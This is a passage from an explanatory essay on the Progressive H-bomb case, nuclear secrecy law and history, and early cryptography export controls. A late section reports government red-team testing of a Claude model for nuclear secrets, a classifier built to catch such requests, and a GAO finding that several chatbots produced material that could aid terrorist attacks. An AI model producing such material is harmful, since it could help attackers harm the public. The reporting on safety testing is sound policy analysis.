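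The government admitted that some of the information was public, but argued that scattered fragments are much less useful than a correct account of the whole. Jack Rosengren, a weapons expert who advised the department, swore that Morland had gone "far beyond any other publication". The government's lawyers cited a recent case about files on the assassination of Martin Luther King. A researcher had claimed that the blacked-out names were public because he could work out many of them. The court held that an expert's ability to piece facts together does not make the result public.

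Warren agreed with the government. He found ideas in the article that were vital to the bomb and that he could not find in public sources. He also gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to recognise the relevant facts, ask the right questions and guess correctly. One able person may work out from public facts something that is still unknown to everyone else. Warren compared Morland to the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

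This is a reasonable point about knowledge, but it has an awkward consequence for private researchers. The more original thought they add to public sources, the stronger the government's case for silencing them.

### How much harm, and how soon?

Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of State, swore that publication would spread thermonuclear weapons and "irreparably impair" national security. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, predicted that it would substantially increase the risk of their spread. The defendants replied that the country was not at war and that the First Amendment does not allow a prior restraint based on conjecture. They accepted that press freedom has limits, but denied that the article would cause the immediate, direct and irreparable harm that might justify an injunction.

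Warren conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large, sophisticated industry and a team of talented scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get its bomb sooner. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb, some 26 years after the United States exploded its first. He recalled that French physicists had overlooked a basic point about chain reactions in the late 1930s, and that for about a year no other nuclear physicist noticed it. He accepted that other countries might get the bomb eventually, but thought a delay could matter greatly, citing Hitler's failure to get the V-1 and V-2 weapons into use early enough to affect the war.

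The judge made a stronger claim in his formal findings than in his opinion. In the opinion he wrote that the article "could possibly" give a country enough information to move faster toward a hydrogen bomb. In the findings he wrote that publication "will result in direct, immediate and irreparable damage", because it would speed up the work of countries that wanted the bomb. The wording in the findings is much closer to the test in Justice Stewart's Pentagon Papers opinion, but the evidence the judge described supports only the weaker claim. For the harm to occur, a foreign government would have to want the weapon, have the necessary industry, learn something decisive from the article and then build a bomb. Floyd Abrams, a press lawyer, told the House committee in 1980 that the government should have to prove that serious harm would surely follow, and that it was "constitutionally unacceptable"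 to restrain speech merely because the material was of a restricted kind.

Warren gave three reasons why the Pentagon Papers ruling did not protect the magazine. First, those papers were historical and described events between three and twenty years old. Second, he thought the government had shown no convincing threat to national security in 1971 beyond some possible embarrassment. Third, a specific statute applied this time. The second reason is the weakest, because Justice White had voted for the newspapers even though he was "confident" that publication would do substantial damage. The third is much stronger, but Warren did not rely on it alone. He also held that the likely harm would have justified an injunction without any statute.

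Warren finally weighed the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly ruled against *The Progressive*, he would seriously infringe First Amendment rights, but a later court could correct him, just as a country can repeal a bad law or overthrow a dictator. If he wrongly ruled against the government, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could correct. He called this difference the "disparity of risk". He also compared the article to a report of troop movements in wartime, the exception from *Near v. Minnesota*, because a modern war could begin without warning.

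The argument is powerful because one of the losses is irreversible. But Warren compared the sizes of the two losses without estimating how likely each was, or how much an injunction would reduce the danger. An injunction was certain to harm the magazine, whereas annihilation was a remote possibility, and stopping this article would prevent it only if nobody else published the same information. Without those estimates, the government can make almost any restriction look justified by describing a terrible enough outcome.

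Warren also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. Knoll had sworn that publication would show that the country's security did not depend on "an oppressive and ineffective system of secrecy". The details were part of the evidence in this article, because Morland could hardly show that an outsider could learn the secret without showing what he had learned.

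### How the case collapsed

The injunction bound the magazine and its writer, but other people soon began to publish. On 25 April Postol and three colleagues at Argonne wrote to Senator John Glenn to complain that the government's own affidavits had given away classified information. The Energy Department classified their letter. Seven newspapers published it anyway, according to The First Amendment Encyclopedia. Around the same time the *Milwaukee Sentinel* ran articles on the bomb by one of its reporters. In a June interview recorded by MPR (1979), the Minnesota public radio network, Knoll said the court order barred him even from saying whether the *Sentinel*'s articles were accurate.

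Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a weapons report written at Livermore in the 1950s in the public section of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs. Officials had declassified this report and another by mistake and put both on the open shelves, where the defendants said the reports had been for several years. Officials removed them as soon as the error came to light. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed all three ideas that the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

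The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. On 15 June, in a second ruling under the name *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), he refused. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read the reports, but he held as a matter of law that declassifying them by mistake had not put them in the public domain. He dismissed the newspaper and magazine articles as too vague and speculative because they listed ideas that might be important without establishing which ones worked. He found that only Morland's article described all three ideas accurately and in detail. The government classified this ruling too, and the defendants were not allowed to read it.

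The court of appeals in Chicago declined to expedite the magazine's appeal, and on 2 July the Supreme Court refused to order it to do so. The majority said that the magazine had lost any right to a faster hearing through its own delays, but two justices dissented. The appeals court did not hear argument until 13 September, almost six months after the injunction.

By then Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, had written to Senator Charles Percy. Hansen had previously run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb, to be won by the first entrant whose design the Energy Department classified. His letter of 27 August set out what he had deduced from public sources and accused prominent government scientists of leaking secrets without being punished. He sent copies to several newspapers. According to the House Government Operations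 Committee, the letter disclosed substantially the same Restricted Data as Morland's article, which Hansen had not seen.

The department told known recipients of the letter that it was classified. On 15 September the government obtained a temporary order against the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley that was about to print the letter. The next day the *Madison Press Connection*, a Wisconsin paper that was not on the government's list of recipients, published the letter.

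On 17 September the Justice Department announced that it would drop both suits because the restricted information was now in print, according to the AP's *H-bomb article restraints ended*. Morland's article appeared in the November issue of *The Progressive*. A month later he published corrections based on Hansen's letter, one of the Los Alamos reports and other sources, so the legal fight had made his account more accurate.

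Officials suspected that sympathetic scientists at the weapons laboratories had helped the writers, as Babcock and O'Toole (1979) reported in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*. The Justice Department considered prosecutions, and Livermore investigated one of its physicists, Hugh DeWitt, over his handling of classified information, including some in an affidavit he wrote for the case. In a settlement in September 1980, the government agreed not to prosecute anyone, and the court released about 95 per cent of the secret case papers. The magazine paid its own legal costs of about $250,000. Warren refused to remove his orders from the record.

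### What no court decided

The Progressive wanted a ruling even after it was free to publish. Its own account, *Wrestling with Leviathan*, says the magazine was "vigorously resisting" the government's attempt to have the case declared moot. Federal courts do not decide moot cases, in which a decision can no longer make a practical difference to the parties. Once the government stopped asking for the injunction, the judges had no request left to rule on. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit issued a one-word decision, "Dismissed", in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) on 1 October.

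So no appeals court decided whether Restricted Data includes information that private people develop on their own, or whether the definition is too broad or vague. Nor did any decide whether the Act authorises an order against a publisher, or whether the First Amendment permits one when the feared harm depends on what foreign governments do later. The judges also never ruled on the government's argument on appeal that the First Amendment does not protect technical data at all. No jury considered whether to convict Morland after publication.

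Even Warren had not reached a final judgment. To issue a preliminary injunction, he had to find only that the government was reasonably likely to win, that irreparable harm would otherwise follow, and that the balance of interests favoured the government. Richard Parker's (2009) encyclopedia entry, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, says that the opinion still provides precedent for later decisions. Lawyers can cite it, but no other judge has to follow a trial court's preliminary ruling, and no higher court reviewed this one. The House committee called its value as precedent "unclear", which seems more accurate.

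### How the lawsuit confirmed the secret

Before March 1979, a reader of Morland's article would have had no good way to tell whether he was right. He was an economics graduate with a theory, and others had published theories too. Government weapons experts are supposed to neither confirm nor deny the accuracy of such articles, and the Energy Department could have followed that rule when Day asked it to check the draft.

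During the lawsuit, the government released an affidavit in which Secretary Brown swore that Morland's paper "describes correctly, in general, the basic principles" of the weapon. Rosengren's affidavit, also public, said that Morland had gone further than anyone else in identifying the kind of design the United States used. Kidder, DeWitt and the Argonne scientists complained that officials had themselves breached security by releasing these statements. Sewell replied that the Energy and Justice Departments had judged Rosengren's affidavit unclassified.

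The government could have avoided some of this by keeping both affidavits secret, but anyone who heard about the lawsuit could still have guessed that Morland was at least roughly right. To get an injunction, the government had to show that the article was accurate and contained something new, since an inaccurate article would not help a foreign bomb designer. Warren had reasoned in June that the article was most valuable for picking out the correct ideas from among many possible ones. The lawsuit gave the same kind of help to anyone who obtained a copy of the article.

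### Was it worth suing?

The best argument for suing is that the article was an accurate and unusually complete account of the country's most destructive weapon, and its publication could not be undone. The United States had also promised, in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to help other countries acquire such weapons. The department had asked only for cuts, and Morland could have made his political case without the technical passages. Even a modest chance of slowing one country's progress might justify delaying a magazine article.

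The department still defended its decision in June 1980, telling the House committee that born secrecy was as vital in an age of nuclear proliferation and terrorism as it had been after the Second World War. It argued that the Act had worked well in court, since judges had granted orders against both publications, and that only "unfortunate factual developments" had defeated the effort.

Representative Paul McCloskey thought this missed the point. "It didn't suppress the information," he told Energy Department officials at a hearing in March 1980. He asked whether the threat of using the law had become more useful to them than the law itself. Eric Fygi, the department's deputy general counsel, answered that this "may very well be true". Abrams told the committee that the statute "cannot work", because the government cannot make information secret again once it is public. The department kept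 the Argonne letter classified until March 1980, long after newspapers had printed it, while admitting that it was no longer trying to control the letter's spread.

Critics could also question how much the secret mattered. William Sweet, a writer whom the House committee quoted at length, found that none of six major studies of nuclear proliferation published since 1974 had a chapter on hydrogen bombs. He suggested that experts may have thought the main damage was done once a country had an atomic bomb, which it needs before it can build a hydrogen bomb.

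The critics have the stronger argument about results. The government kept the article out of print for about six months, but in doing so it confirmed the article's accuracy and drew far more attention to the subject than a magazine with a circulation of about 40,000 could have. An injunction works best when only a few known people have the information, and here the government did not know which newspapers had Hansen's letter. However, Hansen's work does not show that someone would have published the secret without the lawsuit. Before he wrote, DeWitt had sent him a copy of the Argonne letter, which existed only because of the case.

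### The rule since 1979

Congress held hearings on the affair but left the born-secret rule in place, and no court appears to have tested it since. In later disputes the government has usually had another ground to rely on. When Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos employee, wrote a book about his visits to China, the government tried to block parts of it. According to his lawyers' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2001), the Energy Department dropped its objections after the two sides agreed on changes to certain passages. The remaining dispute concerned the secrecy agreement Stillman had signed as an employee, a kind of agreement Morland had never signed.

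A more recent ruling concerned documents that the Navy had released by mistake to Ground Zero, an anti-nuclear group. In August 2020 Judge Ronald Leighton (2020) refused to restrict the group's use of them. The documents had been public for eight years, and he noted that the Navy's witnesses all spoke only of what disclosure "could" do. The case was not decided under the Atomic Energy Act, so it does not overrule Warren. But Leighton rejected the kind of evidence about possible harm that Warren had found sufficient in 1979.

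## How well nuclear secrecy has held

Judge Warren had to guess whether keeping Morland's article out of print would slow other countries down, but the record since 1945 provides some evidence. Spies have stolen American atomic secrets, foreign scientists have worked some out for themselves, and the United States has published others, sometimes mistakenly. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 by the 1970s. Secrecy may be part of the reason, but so may the difficulty of making bomb material and governments' efforts to stop one another from making it.

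### Spies

The Soviet government knew what the Manhattan Project was for, though few people even at the top of the American government did. Britain secretly decided in 1941 to begin research on a bomb, and an informant in the British civil service told Moscow within days, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. Soviet spies also heard about the American project before the FBI did, but they had trouble recruiting American scientists. The historian John Earl Haynes, in an account published by the Nuclear Museum, says that for a couple of years Moscow learned about the Manhattan Project mainly through Britain, which had partly merged its programme with the American one.

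Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British delegation in 1944. He gave the Soviets secret information on the atomic bomb and later on the hydrogen bomb. American codebreakers uncovered him only in 1949, when they decrypted old Soviet cables. He signed a confession in January 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Four days after the confession, President Harry Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), it is unclear whether the case affected that decision, but it did influence Truman's next one. Theodore Hall, an American physicist who worked at Los Alamos as a teenager, also passed information on the bomb to the Soviets, but the government never charged him.

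The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, years earlier than American predictions, according to The Nation. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the work by one to two years, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Other experts have since given the same estimate. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, said in an interview with D'Agostino (2021) that the Soviets used Fuchs's material as a target and a check on their own results rather than as a blueprint, so they still had to do most of the work.

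Dean's estimate also suggests that keeping out one of the best-informed spies in history would have delayed the Soviet bomb by roughly a year or two. The estimate is only an official's guess, and other spies were at work too. It also concerns a very large country with excellent physicists, and a smaller one might have gained more from the same secrets.

### Independent rediscovery

By the spring of 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had the bomb, and China was about to test one (Nautilus, 2026). The senators who wrote the 1946 Act had expected other countries to discover these "secrets of nature", but the early nuclear powers are imperfect evidence of independent rediscovery. The Soviets had spies, Britain had taken part in the Manhattan Project, and China received Soviet technical help in the 1950s. France, which tested its first bomb in early 1960, comes closer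 to independent rediscovery, although some of its scientists had worked on the Allied project in Canada during the war. After August 1945 every country also knew that a bomb could be built, which the Manhattan Project's scientists had not known when they started.

Parts of the technology provide clearer examples. European companies had done much of the recent work on gas centrifuges by 1960. In California, Charles Hansen pieced together an account of the hydrogen bomb without seeing Morland's.

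The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997), by a committee chaired by the physicist Albert Narath, explains why some secrets last longer than others. A shipping date or a war plan exists only because someone decided on it, so an adversary has to steal it or be told. Any skilled investigator can discover a fact about nature, so it stays secret only until someone does. Techniques fall in between, because there may be several ways to reach the same result. A rival might miss all of them for years or find a cheaper one immediately.

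Narath's group made an exception for facts about nature that are very hard to observe. Measurements from nuclear test explosions are an example, because a country without nuclear bombs cannot easily repeat them. The group also thought that breakthroughs might be easier to protect than results that come from steady progress along a familiar line of research, because outsiders are already pursuing that line.

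### Release by the government

The first large release came on 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, when the army published an official history of the project by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist. The Smyth Report covered the underlying physics, the organisation of the work and the main methods of producing bomb material, but left out the design of the weapon. Scientists could discuss what was in the report, but risked prosecution if they went beyond it. Foreign governments could also learn from it which methods the Americans had thought worth pursuing on an industrial scale.

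The next comparable disclosure came almost fifty years later. In December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the Secretary of Energy, revealed that the government had kept a fifth of all American nuclear tests secret, including some that released radiation into the environment. She also released information on plutonium production and fusion energy. In 1994, after public meetings around the country, the government declassified more information, including a list of every test, although the Defense Department had not yet agreed to release the explosive power of those after 1962.

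Officials quickly abandoned this openness in the name of preventing proliferation, according to Wilson's (2021) *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy. They could stop making new disclosures but, as the Federation of American Scientists (2021) pointed out, could not take back O'Leary's.

**Mistaken declassification.** In the late 1990s Congress worried that agencies outside the Department of Energy were accidentally releasing nuclear secrets when they opened old files, and it required the department to report what it found. Reviewers rechecked records already on the public shelves at the National Archives. The department's *Second Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999) covered about 52 million pages and identified 25 documents that agencies should not have released, containing about 40 classified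 pages. The documents were all at least 25 years old and had been public for one to four years. The department thought some contained information that could help someone obtain a nuclear weapon, but it had no direct evidence that any reader had obtained and used the secrets.

By the summer of 2006, reviewers had checked 204 million pages and found 2,766 documents containing classified information, at a cost of nearly $22 million. Aftergood (2006), in *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*, quotes William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, who calculated that each withdrawn page had cost around $3,300 to find. That implies reviewers withdrew roughly 6,600 pages, or about one in every 30,000 they checked. The rate varied widely between sets of files. One batch of 2.5 million pages contained nine classified pages, while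 another of 465,000 contained 736.

The page counts are a poor measure of the harm the disclosures could do. In *Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Nuclear Info*, another report from 2006, Aftergood notes that the most common mistake was to reveal where the military had once stored nuclear weapons. Some releases concerned weapon design. Burr thought it reasonable to retrieve those, but complained that the department was also impounding documents with little or no sensitivity. He also wondered whether an adversary would really have found the sensitive documents among all the others in the archives.

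In March 2006 the American government opened a website of documents captured in Iraq. Some of those posted that autumn described Iraq's covert nuclear research before the 1991 Gulf War. *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* (Aftergood, 2006) says that officials had reviewed the documents and cleared them for release. Officials from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, complained about the material, according to the Las Vegas Sun. On 2 November the *New York Times* reported that weapons experts considered parts of it dangerously detailed. The government took the site down that night, but it could not recall copies that people had already made.

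### The Nth Country Experiment

By 1964 analysts had begun to speak of the "Nth country", meaning whichever state might get the bomb next. That year the Livermore laboratory tried to measure how much protection secrecy gave by testing whether a few capable physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from public sources alone.

The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving papers. The laboratory picked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could read anything unclassified and get help with computing, but they had to avoid secret information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's facial expression would give them a hint. All three received full security clearances, because any weapon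 design they produced would be born secret.

Livermore had expected the work to take a year, but Dobson and Selden took three, and were ready for a "hypothetical test" of their design in April 1967. They then gave classified briefings across the government. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the project's report, introduced the briefings by calling the experiment a success. The State Department's notice for its own briefing described the design as "workable". Many years later, Dobson recalled Frank telling the pair that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

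Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts that the physicists' bomb would have worked as planned. Censors have removed most of the laboratory's evaluation from the report. In what remains, two Livermore reviewers say that their own detailed calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures and that the physicists were overconfident. Wellerstein found no statement in the report that anyone except the designers expected the bomb to work as planned. He guesses that it would have produced a few kilotons at most, if it exploded at all. Frank's remark comes from one person's memory of a conversation decades earlier, and "the same order of magnitude" covers a wide range.

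Frank put Dobson and his colleagues in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates, and he doubted that just any three physicists could have done what they did. They also worked at a weapons laboratory, and their report listed what they took to be possible security leaks there and in the published literature. They only had to design a bomb on paper. They said they could see no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test explosion, so we can learn little from their work about the secret in the *Progressive* case.

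Judging by the experiment, a small, talented team in the mid-1960s could probably get a long way towards a first atomic bomb without classified information. Nobody outside the classified system can say whether this team's design would have worked.

### Why so few countries have the bomb

Supporters of secrecy can point to the graphite measurement that American physicists withheld in 1940. Quist describes a second withheld paper, by the Princeton physicist L. A. Turner, on making plutonium. It might have shown German scientists another route to a bomb, perhaps an easier one than enriching uranium. The Fuchs case suggests that even the Soviet Union would have taken longer to build a bomb without stolen information. If a country has to spend an extra year or billion dollars, other governments have more time to notice and talk it out of the project. Wellerstein told D’Agostino that this was not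 a "crazy argument", though he thought evidence for it was hard to find.

Secrecy may also matter more for a weak country than for a strong one. The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995), an independent study that O'Leary requested, found that a country no longer needed classified information to build a simple bomb, but that such information could make it significantly easier. It also pointed out that old designs had become more sensitive after the Cold War, because the Soviet Union had no use for outdated American technology but a poorer country or a terrorist group might find that simpler methods suited it best. Two years later, Narath's group similarly concluded that classification "may delay, but cannot prevent" a first nuclear weapon, though it could add significantly to the time and cost of developing more advanced ones.

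The case for material controls starts from the fact that a weapon design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, which the Livermore physicists never had to produce. In their report, they identified producing the material as the main expense and put the cost of a reactor and the associated processing plants at about $60 million in 1960s money, with several hundred staff and running costs of around $10 million a year. A project of that size is much harder to hide than a document. Other governments can look for the plants, refuse to sell the equipment, ask for inspections or threaten an attack. The National Security Archive calls access to this material the most significant barrier to proliferation, though it accepts that weapon designs deserve special protection.

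Written information is also only part of the know-how needed to build a bomb. Frank told his audiences that after the war many people had believed the atomic bomb had a secret that would fit on a few sheets of paper. He thought that most technical people knew better, because understanding is harder to pass on than a blueprint. Wellerstein, who has not studied chemistry since high school, says that following written instructions for converting plutonium from one form to another would probably get him killed. He finds that access to written secrets seldom explains why countries that tried to build a bomb succeeded or failed, and that cost, politics, treaties, allies, enemies and sabotage explain more.

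Treaties and inspections depend on nuclear material being hard to make and hide. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without the bomb promise not to acquire one, and international inspectors check their nuclear material. Inspections can fail, as they did in Iraq, which had joined the treaty and still ran a covert programme before 1991. But countries such as Germany and Japan have for decades had the scientists and industry to build a bomb and have chosen not to, which American secrecy cannot explain.

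The two explanations overlap, because the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules also cover methods of producing the material. A country with good centrifuge drawings can enrich uranium more easily than one that has to develop centrifuges from scratch, so material controls owe some of their success to secrecy about production. Even so, in the best-documented case secrecy appears to have caused a delay of a year or two, and delays of that length are unlikely to explain why the number of nuclear powers has stayed at nine for so long. Scarce material and the decisions of governments are probably the main reasons.

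According to Wilson, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, argued in the early postwar years for controlling nuclear materials more than knowledge in documents, the reverse of the system that was adopted. Wilson suggests that Congress might never have created Restricted Data if General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had not leaked news of the Soviet spy ring in Canada while a committee was working on the 1946 law.

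### The costs

The National Research Council reported in 1995 that the Energy Department spent nearly $100 million a year directly on its classification system, and judged that the indirect costs were probably several times larger. The department held about 280 million classified pages, a figure the Council considered very uncertain. Reviewing them by the usual methods would have taken almost 9,000 person-years. The department was creating new classified documents faster than it was releasing old ones.

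Officials have good reason to classify too much. An official who wrongly releases a secret may do permanent damage and take the blame, whereas one who wrongly keeps something secret will probably never hear about it. Wellerstein, a critic of the system, admits that the benefit of releasing any particular technical detail is usually modest and the worst case is frightening, so waiting a few years seems sensible. Officials who make that choice thousands of times end up with an enormous collection of secrets, most of them unimportant. Some redactions are also arbitrary. Wellerstein once received two copies of the same classification guide, censored by different people, and could sometimes recover a whole passage by combining them.

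Narath's group partly blamed the law, saying that the "born classified" rule encouraged overclassification. It recommended changing the definition of Restricted Data from "all data concerning" nuclear weapons and materials to "all data designated by the Secretary of Energy concerning" them. Restricted Data would then have worked much more like other classified information. Congress had considered and dropped a very similar proposal in 1954, and it did not adopt this one either.

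The damage to research is harder to measure. During the war, Groves insisted that scientists learn only what they needed for their own tasks. Quist found that this rule significantly delayed work in at least one case and allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In civilian work, secrecy helped end the private centrifuge companies and complicated KMS's laser fusion business. Nobody can say what those firms would have achieved, or whether their success would have helped another country build a bomb.

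Secrecy also kept the public from judging its own government. For decades the US government concealed a fifth of its nuclear tests, as well as the fact that its researchers had exposed patients to radiation in the 1940s without their informed consent. Wellerstein argues that secrecy contributed to the huge size of the Cold War arsenal because few people outside the government knew how large it had become. Secrecy also discourages discussion of information already public. He says even scholars avoid topics such as the president's authority to use nuclear weapons because they assume the important facts must be secret.

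Both reviews of the 1990s recommended protecting less information and protecting it better. The National Research Council called this building "high fences around narrow areas". Narath's group recommended action to declassify 62 topics and stricter protection for 137 others, including the most sensitive parts of weapon design. It expected that having fewer secrets, and fewer people with access to them, would make strong security more practical. The reviewers had security clearances and had examined the secrets in detail, and the public comments they received broadly agreed with their advice. Even critics who wanted far more openness generally accepted that critical weapon designs should stay secret.

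### AI models and Restricted Data

Morland needed months to collect and connect his facts. A large language model has already been trained on a great deal of public text and can combine facts from many places in one answer. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Atomic Energy Act could apply to such an answer. Since Warren treated a new synthesis of public facts as secret, a developer whose model explains how to build a nuclear weapon may be communicating Restricted Data to the user.

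They also consider whether the developer's state of mind would satisfy the Act's "reason to believe" test. In the *Progressive* case, Warren largely assumed that the test was met once he had decided that the article was dangerous. AI companies have publicly warned that their models may soon pose nuclear risks, and prosecutors could use those warnings as evidence against them. This would create an unfortunate incentive, because a company that said nothing about the danger would be in a better legal position than one that tested for it and published the results.

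Zhang and Henderson suggest that if nuclear secrets can be retrieved from a model with publicly downloadable weights, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the information there. On this theory, a developer could create a classified object without noticing, post it online and have no way to get it back. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's output, so perhaps only the unfiltered answers would be secret.

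The theory follows from the wording of the Act, but Zhang and Henderson go too far when they see a "high chance" that developers would be held liable for nuclear answers drawn from public sources. Their main precedent is Warren's ruling, which was only preliminary. The Energy Department's regulations also direct officials to consider whether information is so widely known that classifying it would make the classification system look foolish. Much of the information a model can produce about nuclear weapons will be that widely known, and much of the rest may be wrong. Zhang and Henderson cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976 and whose work, they say, the government classified. But Wellerstein notes that experts criticised Phillips's design, like the one from Livermore, because nobody could be confident that it would work.

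AI developers also have difficulty checking whether their models reveal nuclear secrets, because most of their employees are not allowed to know what the secrets are. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began testing models made by the AI company Anthropic. Its staff tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of a Claude model in a top-secret computing environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

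After a year of testing, the agency wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. The agency couldn't reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so they tested the classifier on several hundred invented prompts instead of real examples. It caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

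Real conversations were harder to classify. Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, where it flagged some people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second system that reviewed several flagged conversations together correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. These results are encouraging, but a few hundred invented prompts are a milder test than a determined expert would be, and the classifier missed about one dangerous prompt in twenty. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other developers, but they do not have to adopt it. The approach would not help much with downloadable models, since users run those on their own computers and can leave out the classifier.

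Safeguards on commercial chatbots do not always work. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok had all produced information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). That does not mean that any of them disclosed Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson want the government to tell developers when a model's nuclear knowledge becomes a legal problem, and to give smaller companies a regular way to have their models tested. They also question whether restricting information is still the right approach if ordinary people can use models that reconstruct nuclear secrets. Governments might then do better to concentrate on the later steps in making a weapon, which for a nuclear bomb would mean controlling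 uranium and plutonium.

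## Secrecy for mathematics: cryptography research, 1977 to 1999

An encryption method, unlike a nuclear bomb, needs no rare material, and anyone with an ordinary computer can use it. The American government's long dispute with academic cryptographers is therefore the closest precedent for controlling algorithms.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of a second, private key can decrypt it. Strangers could therefore communicate privately without first exchanging a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the American government's own, feared that such research would lead foreign governments to adopt ciphers the agency could not break, or expose the principles behind the ciphers it relied on.

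### The 1977 letter

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that published much of the new cryptography research. He warned that researchers who discussed this work might be breaking the export laws. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations covered cryptographic devices and unclassified "technical data" about them, along with tanks and missiles. Explaining such data to a foreigner could count as exporting it, even at a conference in the United States.

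Published information was exempt from the rules, but a footnote made the publisher responsible for getting approval to publish. The House Committee on Government Operations quoted a contractor as saying that the rules no longer applied once information had been published, but that publishing it might itself violate them.

The government prosecuted nobody, and the Senate's intelligence committee later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own initiative, but the researchers could not know that in 1977. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two of his students' papers himself because Stanford's lawyers thought the students would be harder to defend. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) temporarily stopped mailing out a paper by Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who had found a practical public-key system.

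In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the President's science adviser that the regulations were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on private cryptographic research. The government did not make this opinion public for about two years, and lawyers at the NSA and the Defense Department disagreed with it. In February 1980 the State Department announced that the footnote did not require anyone to submit work before publication. It exempted basic theory but not algorithms "purporting to have advanced cryptologic application", so the exemption did little to help mathematicians whose theoretical work consisted of such algorithms.

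In April 1977 two NSA officials told the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the academic work, that a presidential directive gave the agency control over cryptography. The foundation had already checked and found no such directive for research. It agreed to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of proposals, but refused to accept secret reviews. In August 1980 the foundation told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his proposal because the NSA wanted to pay for them. Adleman said he would not take the NSA's money, partly because he feared the agency might later want to classify his results.

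### How a secrecy order works

The agency had a firmer legal power over inventors who applied for patents. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights in return for a description good enough for a skilled person to reproduce the invention. In 1950 a Navy patent lawyer explained the danger of such disclosure with the example of a new paint for ships' hulls. He said he could give anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to work out how to make it in a reasonable time, but the patent application was "a book which tells the complete story". The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allowed wartime powers to suppress such descriptions to continue in peacetime.

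Patent Office staff compare every patent application with a list of sensitive technologies supplied by the defence agencies. The current list is classified. According to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026), the last edition available to the public dates from 1971 and includes inflatable boats and solar generators. If an application looks sensitive, the office shows it to the relevant agencies. If the head of one of them decides that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, even if the government neither owns the invention nor paid for it.

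A secrecy order blocks the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention without permission. The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) describes three types of order. The first mainly prevents unlawful exports and otherwise leaves the inventor as free as possible to use the information. The second requires the inventor to treat the application like other classified material. The third is a general order for the remaining cases. Someone who knowingly violates an order faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Commissioner can also declare the invention abandoned, which ends any claim to compensation.

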